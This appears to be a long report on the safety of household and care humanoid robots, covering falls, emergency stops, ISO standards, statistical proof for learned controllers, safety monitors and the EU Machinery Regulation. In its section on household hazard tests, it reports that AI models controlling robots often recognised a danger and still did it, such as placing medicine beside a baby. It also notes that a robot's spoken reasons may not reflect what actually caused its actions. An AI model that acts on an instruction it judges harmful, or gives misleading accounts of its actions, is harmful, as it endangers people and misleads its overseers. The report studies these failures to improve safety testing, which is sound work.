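Contact limits assume that the robot stays upright. If the example robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, gravity releases 30 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 235 joules, which is 150 times the energy limit for the chest.

Only part of the 235 joules would reach a person, because a robot that topples onto a standing adult makes contact before it has fallen all the way. If the robot were a uniform rod 1.6 m tall, it would have released about 32 joules by the time it leaned 30 degrees. Some of that energy would remain as motion when the person was pushed back, leaving about 25 joules to compress the chest, still 16 times the limit. The robot's joints and shell would absorb some of this, and its arms might take part of the fall. The spring model suits light contact, so it cannot predict how serious the injury would be.

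The danger is greater for a toddler sitting on the floor. The robot hits the child near the end of its fall, when most of its potential energy has become kinetic, and the floor prevents the child from moving away. Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid that fails completely could trap pets, toddlers or elderly people under it.

The average humanoid in the data weighs 66 kg. A robot of that weight may travel towards an adult's chest at up to 0.35 metres per second, only slightly slower than the example robot, but its fall from the same height releases 518 joules. Low weight therefore helps much more in a fall than in an ordinary collision.

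A robot can also meet every contact limit and still fall on its user. The 59-newton pull that tips the example robot is less than half the force it is allowed to apply to a trapped chest. A laboratory that measured only contact forces would pass the robot. Similarly, Prather and Keller say that helping an elderly person out of bed is beyond the existing standard for robots that work alongside people.

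### Why a balancing robot cannot just switch off

When something fails, most machines go to a simple safe state by cutting the power. A saw or a factory arm then brakes to a standstill and stays there, even if every computer in it has crashed, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap". They work for Siemens, which makes the safety controller they used, and they set out to find which part of a humanoid's safety system nobody can yet certify. Their robot, a Unitree G1, moved a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 m work cell. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone interrupted its beams, the safety controller sent a wireless stop command, and the robot's own balancing software then had to bring it to a standstill.

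Established methods could cover every step until the command left the controller. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machinery, the last step is a pair of switches that cut the power, with an estimated dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 per billion hours. The humanoid uses its balancing software in place of those switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, and it runs on a computer that is not built for safety functions.

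The robot also took a long time to stop. Detection, processing and transmission took about 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to halt. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. It would be nearly 1.3 seconds if the wireless link used the full delay their settings allow.

ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective sensors, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, someone could cover almost 1.8 metres before the robot stopped, and the gap between them would shrink by even more if the robot was walking towards them. Few kitchens have that much free space. Keeping a safe distance can work in a fenced cell, but a household robot will sometimes come within reach of people before it can stop.

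Stopping a walking robot faster can be more dangerous, because braking too hard can push it past the point where it can recover its balance and make it fall. If the emergency stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. Even after a successful stop, it needs power and working software to stay upright.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

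- **An active standstill.** The robot keeps its power and holds a balanced position, as in the Siemens cell. The team cut communications in four ways, three times each, and the robot stopped without falling every time, within 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 22 per cent.
- **Early warning.** A learned monitor estimates whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it no longer can. Ding and colleagues expect this to reduce the risk, but a prediction from training data does not by itself provide the failure rate that certification requires.
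- **A softer fall.** Other research aims to detect a fall early and control it so that it does less damage. Most of this work protects the robot, and a fall that spares its motors is not necessarily the one that spares a person.
- **A stable base.** A robot with a wide, heavy, wheeled base stays upright without power. This removes the problem for most chores, at the cost of stairs and narrow gaps.

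None of these solves the problem for the chair skill. If a sensor fails while the robot is holding half of someone's weight, freezing may leave the person hanging from its arm, while letting go may drop them, whether the robot has wheels or legs. The safe response depends on where the person is in the movement, so the maker has to design and test a separate response for each stage, such as lowering the person back into the chair.

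Whether an update after sale can affect a robot's stop function depends on how the robot stays upright. On a stable wheeled base, the power switch works regardless of what the learned controller does, so an examiner's result for the stop function remains valid after an update. If the learned controller also keeps the robot upright, each update can change the stop function. The maker could put the balancing software in a separate module and leave it unchanged, but new skills would still subject the robot to new loads. Software that can balance a robot carrying towels may not be able to balance one with a person pulling on its arm.

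### The dispute over the new ISO 13482

The most prominent criticism of the revised ISO 13482 comes from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), he argued that the revision recognises the right hazards, including unpredictable movements and wrong decisions by the robot, but provides no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise between robot and user.

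Lee's main argument is that a robot's safety can change as people adapt to the robot and it responds to their new behaviour. Suppose the owner gets used to the example robot helping her up. One day she reaches for its arm while it is carrying laundry, and the robot moves away, as it should when someone comes too close during that task. She falls, although no part has failed and the robot has passed its tests for both tasks.

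He also rejects the usual remedy of restricting the conditions in which the robot may operate. He said of the children, pets and clutter in a home, "Those aren't edge cases. Those are the baseline." Any standard has to choose whose gait and risk tolerance count as normal, and Lee objects that older people, often the intended users, have little say in that choice.

Lee is right that two robots can both follow ISO 13482 after passing different tests against different limits, which is the part of the criticism that matters most to a buyer. The maker decides which tests to run and with what settings, based on its own risk assessment, and may use tests other than those ISO describes. Other parts of the criticism go too far. Test methods do exist, since one ISO companion document describes safety tests for robots under the 2014 edition and another ISO document gives guidance on close interaction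 and contact. Enforcement in Europe is the job of market surveillance authorities and courts rather than of the standard.

The committee has reasons for working this way. According to BSI's *Robotics*, the British notice of the project, there was little experience with service robots in 2014, and the first edition paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types. Some of its requirements also did not fully reflect which parts makers could buy. The revision is supposed to draw on the experience of makers who have been through certification and set realistic requirements for each type of robot. Requiring a sensor that nobody sells would not make robots safer, and a fixed force limit based on weak data could give false confidence or needlessly rule out a useful robot.

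These are good reasons to be cautious about a universal force limit for children, but weaker reasons to let every maker choose its own tests. A committee can standardise how to measure the pull that tips a robot over before it decides what pull is acceptable, and buyers could then compare the results. Setting requirements by robot type also works poorly when an update can change a robot's type.

The IEEE study group would start with better categories for robots. Prather and Keller include a proposal to classify robots by what they can do rather than by how they look. The proposed movement scale distinguishes between robots that remain stable when switched off, robots that must balance, robots that step, and robots that can also hold on to handrails. An examiner could use such a scale to decide which stopping tests a robot needs. The report divides the remaining work between organisations,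 with ASTM leading on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds.

The group's view of homes is less convincing. In its table of risks, the group rates support for elderly and disabled people as one of the most demanding uses and lists physical safety first. For general-purpose home assistants, it lists privacy, overreliance and limited ability in cluttered rooms as the main risks but omits physical injury, although the same report warns about toddlers trapped under fallen robots. The two uses are hard to separate because an elderly person may live with a household robot whether or not its maker advertises it as a care robot.

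Others object that the standards concentrate on physical hazards and neglect the robot's decisions. *ARC* points out that they cover collision forces and emergency stops but do not test whether a robot can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise when it should refuse one. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, argues that even recently updated standards do not address highly autonomous robots, and that showing that such robots are safe increasingly depends on statistics. A force limit reduces the harm from a blow, whatever caused the bad decision behind it, but it does not protect a patient if the robot helps her stand an hour after surgery, when she should have stayed in bed.

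## Proving that a learned controller is safe enough

A force limit protects a patient only if the robot keeps to it when a sensor breaks or a program crashes. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such failures. Its methods can show how rarely an emergency stop will fail, but not how often a learned controller will make a bad decision while working properly.

### Performance levels

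A safety function usually uses a sensor, some logic and an actuator. On the example robot, a force sensor in the wrist, a small computer and a brake could stop the arm from pulling too hard on someone. A brake that engages for no reason is usually just a nuisance, but engineers call a failure in any of these parts dangerous if it leaves the person unprotected.

ISO 13849-1, the standard most machine makers use, rates safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) reports an international survey of 715 people in which 90 per cent worked with the standard. It has five performance levels, from a, the weakest, to e. A function at level d, a common target for robots, has between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. At the higher rate, a function running non-stop would fail dangerously about once in 114 years,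 and a fleet of 1,000 robots running non-stop would have nearly nine such failures a year.

The maker works out the required level by asking whether the injury could be permanent or fatal, whether people are exposed often (for example, more than once every 15 minutes), and whether they can get out of the way. A fall can kill a frail person, and someone halfway out of a chair cannot step aside. If that person uses the robot a few times a day at home, the required level is d. On a ward where one robot helps a patient every ten minutes, it is level e, which is ten times stricter. The same skill in the same robot may therefore need a better safety function in a hospital than in a home.

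To check whether a design reaches its level, an engineer starts with failure data for each part, usually from the supplier's data sheet. A part that fails dangerously once in 100 years on average has a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is just too high for level d. Adding a second channel that can stop the arm by itself lowers the rate, especially if automatic tests catch a fault in either channel. Under the standard, a two-channel design must also score at least 65 out of 100 points for measures that keep a single cause, such as overheating, from disabling both channels.

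The engineer then adds up the dangerous failure rates of the parts in the chain. Ding and colleagues used a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machinery as a comparison. Its sensor side contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, its logic 5.0 and its power switches 1.5. The total of about 7.4 is less than one per cent of what level d allows.

### Faults that nobody can list

This arithmetic works because engineers know how the parts fail. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of the next edition of ISO 13849-2, lists known faults of mechanical, pneumatic, hydraulic and electrical parts, such as short circuits on a circuit board. The lists come from experience, and a maker who rules out a fault has to justify the exclusion in writing.

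A learned controller can do harm even when nothing has broken. The example robot might mistake a toddler under a blanket for a pile of laundry while its camera, computer and motors all work. Every robot of that model would make the same mistake given the same image. Hauke and colleagues call such failures systematic, because the cause lies in the design and only a change to the design removes it. They warn that even the best figures for component failure don't help if the designer has overlooked something fundamental.

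Ordinary software also fails systematically, and ISO 13849-1 requires a disciplined development process for it rather than a failure rate. Programmers write a specification, divide the program into modules, and test first the modules and then the whole program against the specification. It might therefore seem unfair to require a failure rate for a learned controller.

A learned controller cannot go through that process either. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), the final draft of a technical report on AI in safety systems, lists obstacles including the lack of a specification written in advance, the difficulty of separating one behaviour from the rest, and the limited coverage of tests. For example, nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what a toddler under a blanket looks like. Without a specification to check against, the most direct evidence left comes from running the robot and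 counting its failures.

### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of *λ* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, less than | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots running non-stop |
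|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1.25 days |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 42 days |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 125 days |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |

If household robots run only two hours a day, 1,000 of them would need 1,500 days, or more than four years, to reach 3 million hours. The maker would need 50,000 robots to get there in the 30 days before the next update. The research firm Counterpoint expects all manufacturers together to ship roughly that many humanoids in 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

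One dangerous failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the maker would then need 4.7 million hours. The maker would also want to fix the fault, and the corrected software would be a new version with no recorded hours.

The conditions during those hours must also resemble the ones the robot will face later. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, as do the usual hardware calculations, and ISO tells users of one such method to check that the assumption fits their system. A learned controller's failure rate depends on what the robot encounters, so three million hours in flats without children provide little evidence about its safety in a home with a toddler.

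The failure rate of an occasional task should be measured per attempt rather than per hour. To show that the robot drops fewer than one patient in 100,000 lifts, the hospital needs 300,000 lifts without a drop. Its ten robots, each doing 30 lifts a day, would take 1,000 days to reach that number and would receive more than 30 updates in that time.

Simulation is much faster than physical testing. Ten thousand simulated robots running in parallel would complete 3 million hours of operation in 12.5 days. But the result applies to real homes only as far as the simulator reproduces them, and some events, such as a wet hand slipping off a gripper, are hard to simulate.

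### What an update does to the evidence

Once the maker retrains the controller, the old failure rate describes software that is no longer in use. The maker may argue that the two versions behave almost alike, and can test this by feeding the same recorded sensor data to both and comparing their actions. This comparison finds large changes but is weak evidence about rare ones. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36 billion in a million hours. If the two versions agree 99.99 per cent of the time, they still differ in 3.6 million decisions, while level d allows no more than one dangerous failure in that time. The recorded data also stop being realistic as soon as the new version moves differently, because the robot's sensors would then record something else.

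Some evidence can be reused. Under ISO's draft, a maker who builds a validated subsystem into a control system does not have to revalidate the subsystem's inner workings, only what affects its integration. The same reasoning applies to a separate speed cap, such as the one that keeps contact measurements valid after an update, but the maker still has to check that the new software cannot bypass or overload it.

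Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a more general test. *ARC* set out conditions for putting a robot into service, and their paper adds rules for checking that it still complies afterwards. They treat the certified state as a region *B* rather than a single version, and measure how far the robot has moved from it:

Δ(*t*) = the smallest distance between *S*(*t*) and any point in *B*

Here *S*(*t*) is the robot's state at time *t*, including its behaviour. The distance is zero while the robot stays inside the region, so a small update could leave the certificate valid. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can compute this distance as a single number. The maker would have to track indicators instead, such as task errors and changes in sensor data, and would miss any dangerous change that didn't affect them.

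Eide and Holt's rules for particular cases are easier to apply. If a hospital moves its robots from an orthopaedic ward to a dementia ward, the old evidence may no longer be valid, even though the software is the same. Restricting the robot's powers would not fix that, so they call for a new certification or a revision of the conditions the certification covers. They also require any confirmed failure that led to recertification to become a compulsory test. Examiners can then check every later version for that failure, so a record of it can stay useful longer than a clean record.

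### A monitor that can overrule the controller

The main design approach is to add a simpler monitor alongside the learned controller rather than try to prove the controller itself safe. The monitor reads its own sensors, checks a few limits, and slows or stops the robot when the controller is about to exceed one. Engineers write the monitor's rules by hand, so they can verify it with ordinary methods.

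A monitor can greatly reduce test time. If the controller attempts *D* dangerous movements per hour and the monitor misses a fraction *q* of them, *D* × *q* get through per hour. With *D* at one per 100 hours and *q* at one in 10,000, the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. Showing that *D* is no higher than one per 100 hours takes 300 hours without a dangerous attempt, which ten robots can complete in 30 hours. After each update to the controller, the maker could repeat this test and reuse the existing evidence for the monitor.

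Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the monitor's misses are independent of the controller's mistakes. A monitor that shares the controller's camera may miss the same glass door. The monitor's own reliability also needs proof. Ding and colleagues gave their humanoid a laser-ranging obstacle stop but left it out of the certified safety argument because they had not established its performance level or its independence. The Italian company Generative Bionics is building a humanoid with separate safety control and a touch-sensitive skin, according to Robotics & Automation News, but it does not plan its first shipyard tests until early 2027.

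A monitor does not have to wait until the robot reaches a limit. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) concerns a technique that tightens the restriction gradually. In a simple version, *h* is the distance to the nearest person minus a minimum distance, and the monitor allows an approach speed *v* only if

*v* ≤ *αh*

With *α* set to 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.5 m, the robot may approach a person at 1 m/s from 1.5 m away, at 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m, and not at all from 0.5 m. The monitor reduces any faster command to the permitted speed and leaves the rest unchanged. In theory the robot never comes closer than 0.5 m, provided that the distance reading is correct, the motors respond at once and the person stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, it has to start backing away when they are 2.1 m apart, which may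 be impossible in a narrow kitchen.

This design works for quantities that a simple sensor can measure and someone can set a limit on, such as speed, force and distance. It cannot prevent the robot from handing over the wrong medicine, because the right and wrong bottles involve the same speed, force and path. It also cannot prevent a fire from a pan left on the heat, which may start after the robot has put the pan down within those limits and moved on to another task.

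Designers can make some of these hazards measurable. The robot could scan a barcode and compare it with the prescription, or the owner could buy a hob that switches itself off when a pan overheats. These checks are useful, but each covers only one hazard, so the maker still has to list the hazards in advance.

The chair skill is hard for a monitor to supervise, even though the relevant forces can be measured. A minimum-distance rule would forbid the task, so the monitor has to allow contact and limit the pull instead. If it intervenes halfway through the movement, it has to lower the person safely rather than just cut the power. ISO's draft likewise rules out removing power as a safety principle where doing so would make a clamp release a workpiece. Lowering a person safely requires much more software than braking does, and that software is harder to verify.

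### Tests with household hazards

Where a monitor cannot help, safety depends on the controller recognising the danger and acting on it. *HazardArena* (2026) tests this in simulation with pairs of scenes that need the same movements, but only one scene in each pair is dangerous. A robot fails the safety test if it follows a dangerous instruction, such as handing a knife to a baby, however skilfully it does so. Comparing the two scenes shows whether a robot avoided harm or was simply unable to do the task.

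A larger experiment from November 2026 covers ordinary requests that an owner might make. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, built 91 hazardous tabletop scenes and 12 harmless ones for comparison. They took the hazards from British housing guidance, an international guide on child safety and home-insurance surveys. In one scene, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should decline them.

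The team tested two kinds of controller. Twelve were general AI models that used camera images to choose commands such as "pick", "place" or "refuse". Eight were vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers trained to turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. The team gave the general models no safety instructions but told them in the prompt that the home was real. The simulator recorded harm when the scene reached a dangerous state, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

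The table gives results for seven of the general models. In the first column, the model only had to answer whether the instruction was risky. In the others, it controlled the robot.

| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Failed for other reasons | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
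| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |

Most models identified the danger when asked about it but often tried to follow the instruction anyway. GPT-6 Luna classified nearly 96 per cent of the instructions as risky but refused only 13 per cent of them. An examiner who questioned a robot about hazards would therefore learn little about how it behaves. Qwen3-VL-235B had a low harm figure because it failed at most of the tasks.

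Ambiguous instructions were the most dangerous. Across the twelve models, the harm rate was 25 per cent when the original wording revealed the danger, as in a request to put a knife on a baby, and 50 per cent when only the image revealed it, as in "turn on the stove". Disguising the request made little difference. Replacing the names of hazardous objects with vague descriptions raised the harm rate from 37.5 to 40.5 per cent, and adding an innocent-sounding reason lowered it slightly.

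Medicines and cleaning products gave the worst results. The instructions were to put a closed bottle next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten, a hazard that no limit on speed or force would reduce. The models refused 7 per cent and placed the bottle as instructed 61 per cent of the time. They mentioned the hazard in only 8 per cent of these episodes.

In about half of all harmful episodes, the model's written comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. But in two thirds of its harmful episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 detected a danger and tried to work around it, for instance by keeping the arm clear of a baby while leaving medicine beside her. Telling the models that the people and animals were living beings cut the overall harm rate from 37 to 30 per cent. Asking them to reason in writing before acting had almost no effect.

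As released, the vision-language-action models caused little harm because they could do few of the tasks. Chang and colleagues then trained three of them further on demonstrations that contained no hazards. Harm rose from 1 to 11 per cent for OpenVLA, from 2 to 14 per cent for π₀ and from 19 to 35 per cent for π₀.₅. An update that only teaches a robot new skills can thus make it more dangerous, even if nothing in the training data is unsafe, so a less capable version's good safety record is poor evidence that its successor is safe.

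The simulator does not model heat or breakage, so "harm" means a dangerous arrangement of objects rather than an injury, and these percentages are not accident rates. The team also ran the general models at a low reasoning setting where they had one, and without the safety instructions a robot maker would add. Even allowing for this, the models fall far short of functional safety targets. If every dangerous arrangement counted as a dangerous failure, Gemini 4 Argon would stay within a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour only if its owner made a hazardous request at most once every 238,000 hours, or 27 years of non-stop use.

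The gap between judging and acting suggests that a maker could have one model judge each instruction before another carries it out. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed only about 1 per cent of the hazardous instructions when it only had to judge them. That would be a large improvement, although it is still a hundred times the miss rate of one in 10,000 used in the monitor example. Chang and colleagues asked for these judgements only on hazardous instructions, so their results don't measure how often such a judge would also block harmless chores.

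### Safety cases and standards for AI

No single test can show that the example robot is safe enough, so the maker has to combine calculations, measurements and trials. The maker can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated surroundings. The maker starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

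UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies this approach to autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. It lists topics that the argument has to cover, calls for independent assessment, and has the maker track indicators during use that would reveal a false assumption, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test or pass mark. The University of York's AMLAS method covers the learned part, from safety requirements through training data and training to verification and deployment, and developers have to justify their choices at each stage. A companion method from York, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings.

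For the chair skill, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | After the maker retrains the controller |
|---|---|---|
| The arm never pulls harder than a set limit | Failure-rate calculation and force measurements for a separate monitor | Still valid if the monitor and arm are unchanged |
| If a sensor fails, the robot lowers the person into the chair | Fault tests at each stage of the movement | Repeat the tests if the learned controller does the lowering |
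| The robot does not help patients who must stay in bed | Trials with realistic requests and patient records | Repeat the trials |
| The ward matches the test conditions | Inspection of floors, chairs and staffing | Still valid until the ward changes |

Standards bodies are also working out what should count as evidence for a learned component. The technical report whose draft listed the obstacles to testing came out in January 2024 as ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence*. It distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The monitor design is an example of the second use. Putting AI inside the safety function is harder to justify, and EU machinery law has special rules for it. The certification company Nemko points out that the report is guidance and contains no mandatory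 requirements.

The TS 22440 series is meant to add requirements for AI that can be used alongside the existing functional safety standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project for the first part, describes these requirements. The second part gives guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Until it is finished, makers and examiners have to agree case by case on how much evidence a learned controller needs.

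That leaves the maker a lot of influence over its own safety case, and people who already believe a product is safe tend to write arguments that confirm it. A British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had missed serious hazards, partly because they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent assessor can look for such gaps, but the example robot is updated monthly and would need about 120 reviews over its service life. That is practical only if most of the claims in the safety case depend on parts that the updates don't change.

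## Self-evolving behaviour under the EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation will require a notified body, an outside assessor, to assess machine-learned software that performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define that term. Some experts think it covers every trained model, while others think it covers only software that keeps learning after sale. The maker of a household robot can often avoid the question by using conventional software for all safety functions.

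### What changes from the 2006 directive

The regulation replaces Directive 2006/42/EC and applies directly, whereas member states had to write the directive into national law. A European Union notice confirms that the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, though some copies still give 14 January.

The directive was written on the assumption that every machine had a driver or operator responsible for its movements. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the regulation is meant to deal better with autonomous mobile machines, connected equipment and AI that performs safety functions. It also treats software sold separately to perform a safety function as a safety component.

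Type-examination certificates under the directive stay valid until they expire. But makers of products subject to the new AI requirements may need a supplementary certificate covering those requirements, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

### Which learned software needs a notified body

Annex I of the regulation lists the products that need more than the usual self-assessment by the maker. Part A contains six categories that a notified body must always assess. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts in garages. The other two concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" in software that performs safety functions. Item 5 covers safety components sold separately, such as a camera module that robot makers buy to detect people. Item 6 covers such systems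 when a maker builds them into its own machine.

The maker can choose to have the notified body examine a specimen of the design, approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system, or examine every unit. Examining every unit would be impractical for a mass-produced robot.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm that, for item 6, the notified body assesses only the built-in system, not the rest of the machine. It could therefore certify the software that detects people without examining how the robot carries a kettle. A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, long enough for the example robot to receive 60 monthly updates.

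Part B covers chainsaws, devices that detect people, logic units for safety functions and 16 other categories. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise they need a notified body. A machine listed in neither part does not need a notified body, even if no harmonised standard covers its hazards.

Whether a robot falls under item 6 depends first on what counts as a safety function. The European Union defines it as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Three examples from UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d’IA* (2025), written by a French group of machine safety experts, show where the line runs:

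- **Picking parts from a bin.** AI chooses how a factory arm grasps loose parts, but it cannot change the arm's range, speed or acceleration. This is an ordinary function, and the operators need the same protection as they would without AI.
- **Warning a driver.** AI on a construction vehicle recognises a person in its path and sounds an alarm. UNM does not count this as a safety function because the driver has to act, although it warns that drivers may come to rely on the alarm and pay less attention.
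- **Retracting a saw blade.** AI recognises a hand near the blade and makes the blade drop into the table. This is a safety function, even if the saw keeps its other guards, because a failure directly endangers the operator.

The saw was only an illustration. In 2025, UNM knew of no AI system that performed a safety function validated by proven methods.

### What the regulation requires of machines that learn

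Annex III contains the safety requirements that machinery must meet, whoever assesses it. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that the maker can foresee at the time of sale and that could arise later as the machine's behaviour evolves in intended ways. If a robot adapts its grip to each owner's crockery, for example, the maker has to work out how hard it could ever grip. Recital 32, part of the law's explanatory introduction, says the assessment should also cover planned software updates, so a maker that already intends to teach the robot to help people out of chairs should assess that skill before launch.

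Under Section 1.2.1, the maker sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot may learn a quicker route to the kitchen, but it must not learn to pass dangerously close to people. The simplest way to comply is to store the safety limits where the learning software cannot change them.

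Self-evolving machines designed to work with some autonomy must meet further requirements under the same section. They must stay within their "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct them at any time to keep them safe. They must also record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and this data must be kept for a year. A monitor that checks speed and distance ten times a second for two hours a day makes about 26 million checks a year. The regulation does not specify how much detail to keep about each check.

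This log covers only the safety system, so if the learned controller performs no safety function, nobody has to record its decisions. After an accident, the log might show that the monitor never intervened, but not why the robot put a bottle of medicine beside a baby. The data are also kept only to prove conformity when a national authority asks for them, so the rule gives an injured owner no right to see them.

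All machinery must keep a separate log of safety software versions going back five years. If the maker changed the monitor every month, the log would hold 60 versions at a time, half of the robot's lifetime total. If the updates changed only the learned controller, the log might not record any of them. Section 1.1.9 partly fills this gap by requiring the robot to collect evidence of any change to its installed software. The robot must also be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, so a hospital could check that its ten robots match.

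Section 1.1.6 requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to respond suitably to people's words and gestures and to tell operators what it is going to do and why. For the chair skill, the robot might announce that it is about to pull and wait for an answer. The rule protects "operators", meaning people who operate, adjust, clean or otherwise handle the machine. A nurse who gives the command is clearly an operator, but the patient in the chair may be only an "exposed person", so a sensible maker would have the robot tell both. A spoken reason is also weak evidence of why a learned controller acts, since the software may produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with the cause.

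### Two readings of "self-evolving"

On the broad reading, software is self-evolving if it acquired its behaviour through training, even if its parameters never change after sale. The certification company Intertek (2025) supports this reading and includes pre-trained neural networks and frozen models that learned by trial and error, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training and remains once training stops. Intertek sells AI assessments and would benefit from the broad reading. But UNM, whose group included manufacturers and the French labour ministry, also takes the regulation's term to mean a previously trained model operating in a machine.

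On the narrow reading, software is self-evolving only if it can keep learning while in use. The EU AI Act's definition of AI similarly mentions systems that may adapt after deployment. Mücke and Hubert (2025) conclude that an object-recognition model trained once, offline, is not adaptive in that sense. But the two laws use different words, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Recital 54 supports the broad reading. It says these systems need outside assessment because of their "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen model that detects people still depends on its training data and is as opaque as it was during training. The criteria for Part A also support this reading. A category belongs there if it presents a serious risk and, for example, it lacks harmonised standards or existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for it. Both problems affect frozen models.

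Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen model meets the first condition, since it no longer learns, but arguably not the second, since nobody programmed its responses. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machine makers' association VDMA, describes the recital as naming two extremes with many gradations in between. Frozen models fall between those extremes, so the recital does not settle the dispute.

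The best arguments for the narrow reading come from the wording. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes something that changes itself, and if every trained model qualified, the term would add nothing to "machine learning approaches" in the same entry. The drafting history also gives some support, because the final text is narrower than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which covered all software that performs safety functions, including AI systems. That change shows that the legislators wanted to exempt ordinary software, but not that they wanted to exempt frozen models.

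Under the narrow reading, the example robot could go through 120 monthly versions without ever counting as self-evolving. Its behaviour changes with every update, but engineers choose the training data and release each version, so the robot does not change itself. Recital 32 also mentions updates separately from the evolution of behaviour. However, a robot that made small adjustments to its own controller would qualify from the first day.

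Official guidance has not resolved the dispute. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" among the experts drafting the guide's part on AI safety functions. In November 2026, the Commission's machinery expert group approved four chapters of the guide, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The editorial group had still not fully approved the AI draft, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The European Commission has confirmed that the finished guide will not be binding, so a court may have to settle the dispute.

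The broad reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the narrow one is closer to its wording. A maker that uses a frozen model for a safety function would be wise to involve a notified body. Doing so wastes some time and money if the narrow reading is right, but a maker that assesses its own robots risks selling them without a compulsory assessment.

### The example robot and its monitor

The example robot probably counts as machinery, since its maker also sells it to hospitals. Suppose that at launch a separate monitor with hand-written rules limits the robot's speed, its force and how close it gets to people, and handles the emergency stop. The learned controller chooses movements within those limits, much like the AI in UNM's bin-picking example. Because the controller performs no safety function, the maker may do its own assessment of the whole robot on either reading.

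The result changes if learned software takes over part of the protection. The table shows who assesses that software, assuming the maker built it into its own robot.

| What the learned software does | Safety function? | Assessor on the broad reading | Assessor on the narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds towels within the monitor's limits | No | Maker | Maker |
| Detects people so that the robot slows down | Yes | Notified body | Maker, unless the software goes on learning |
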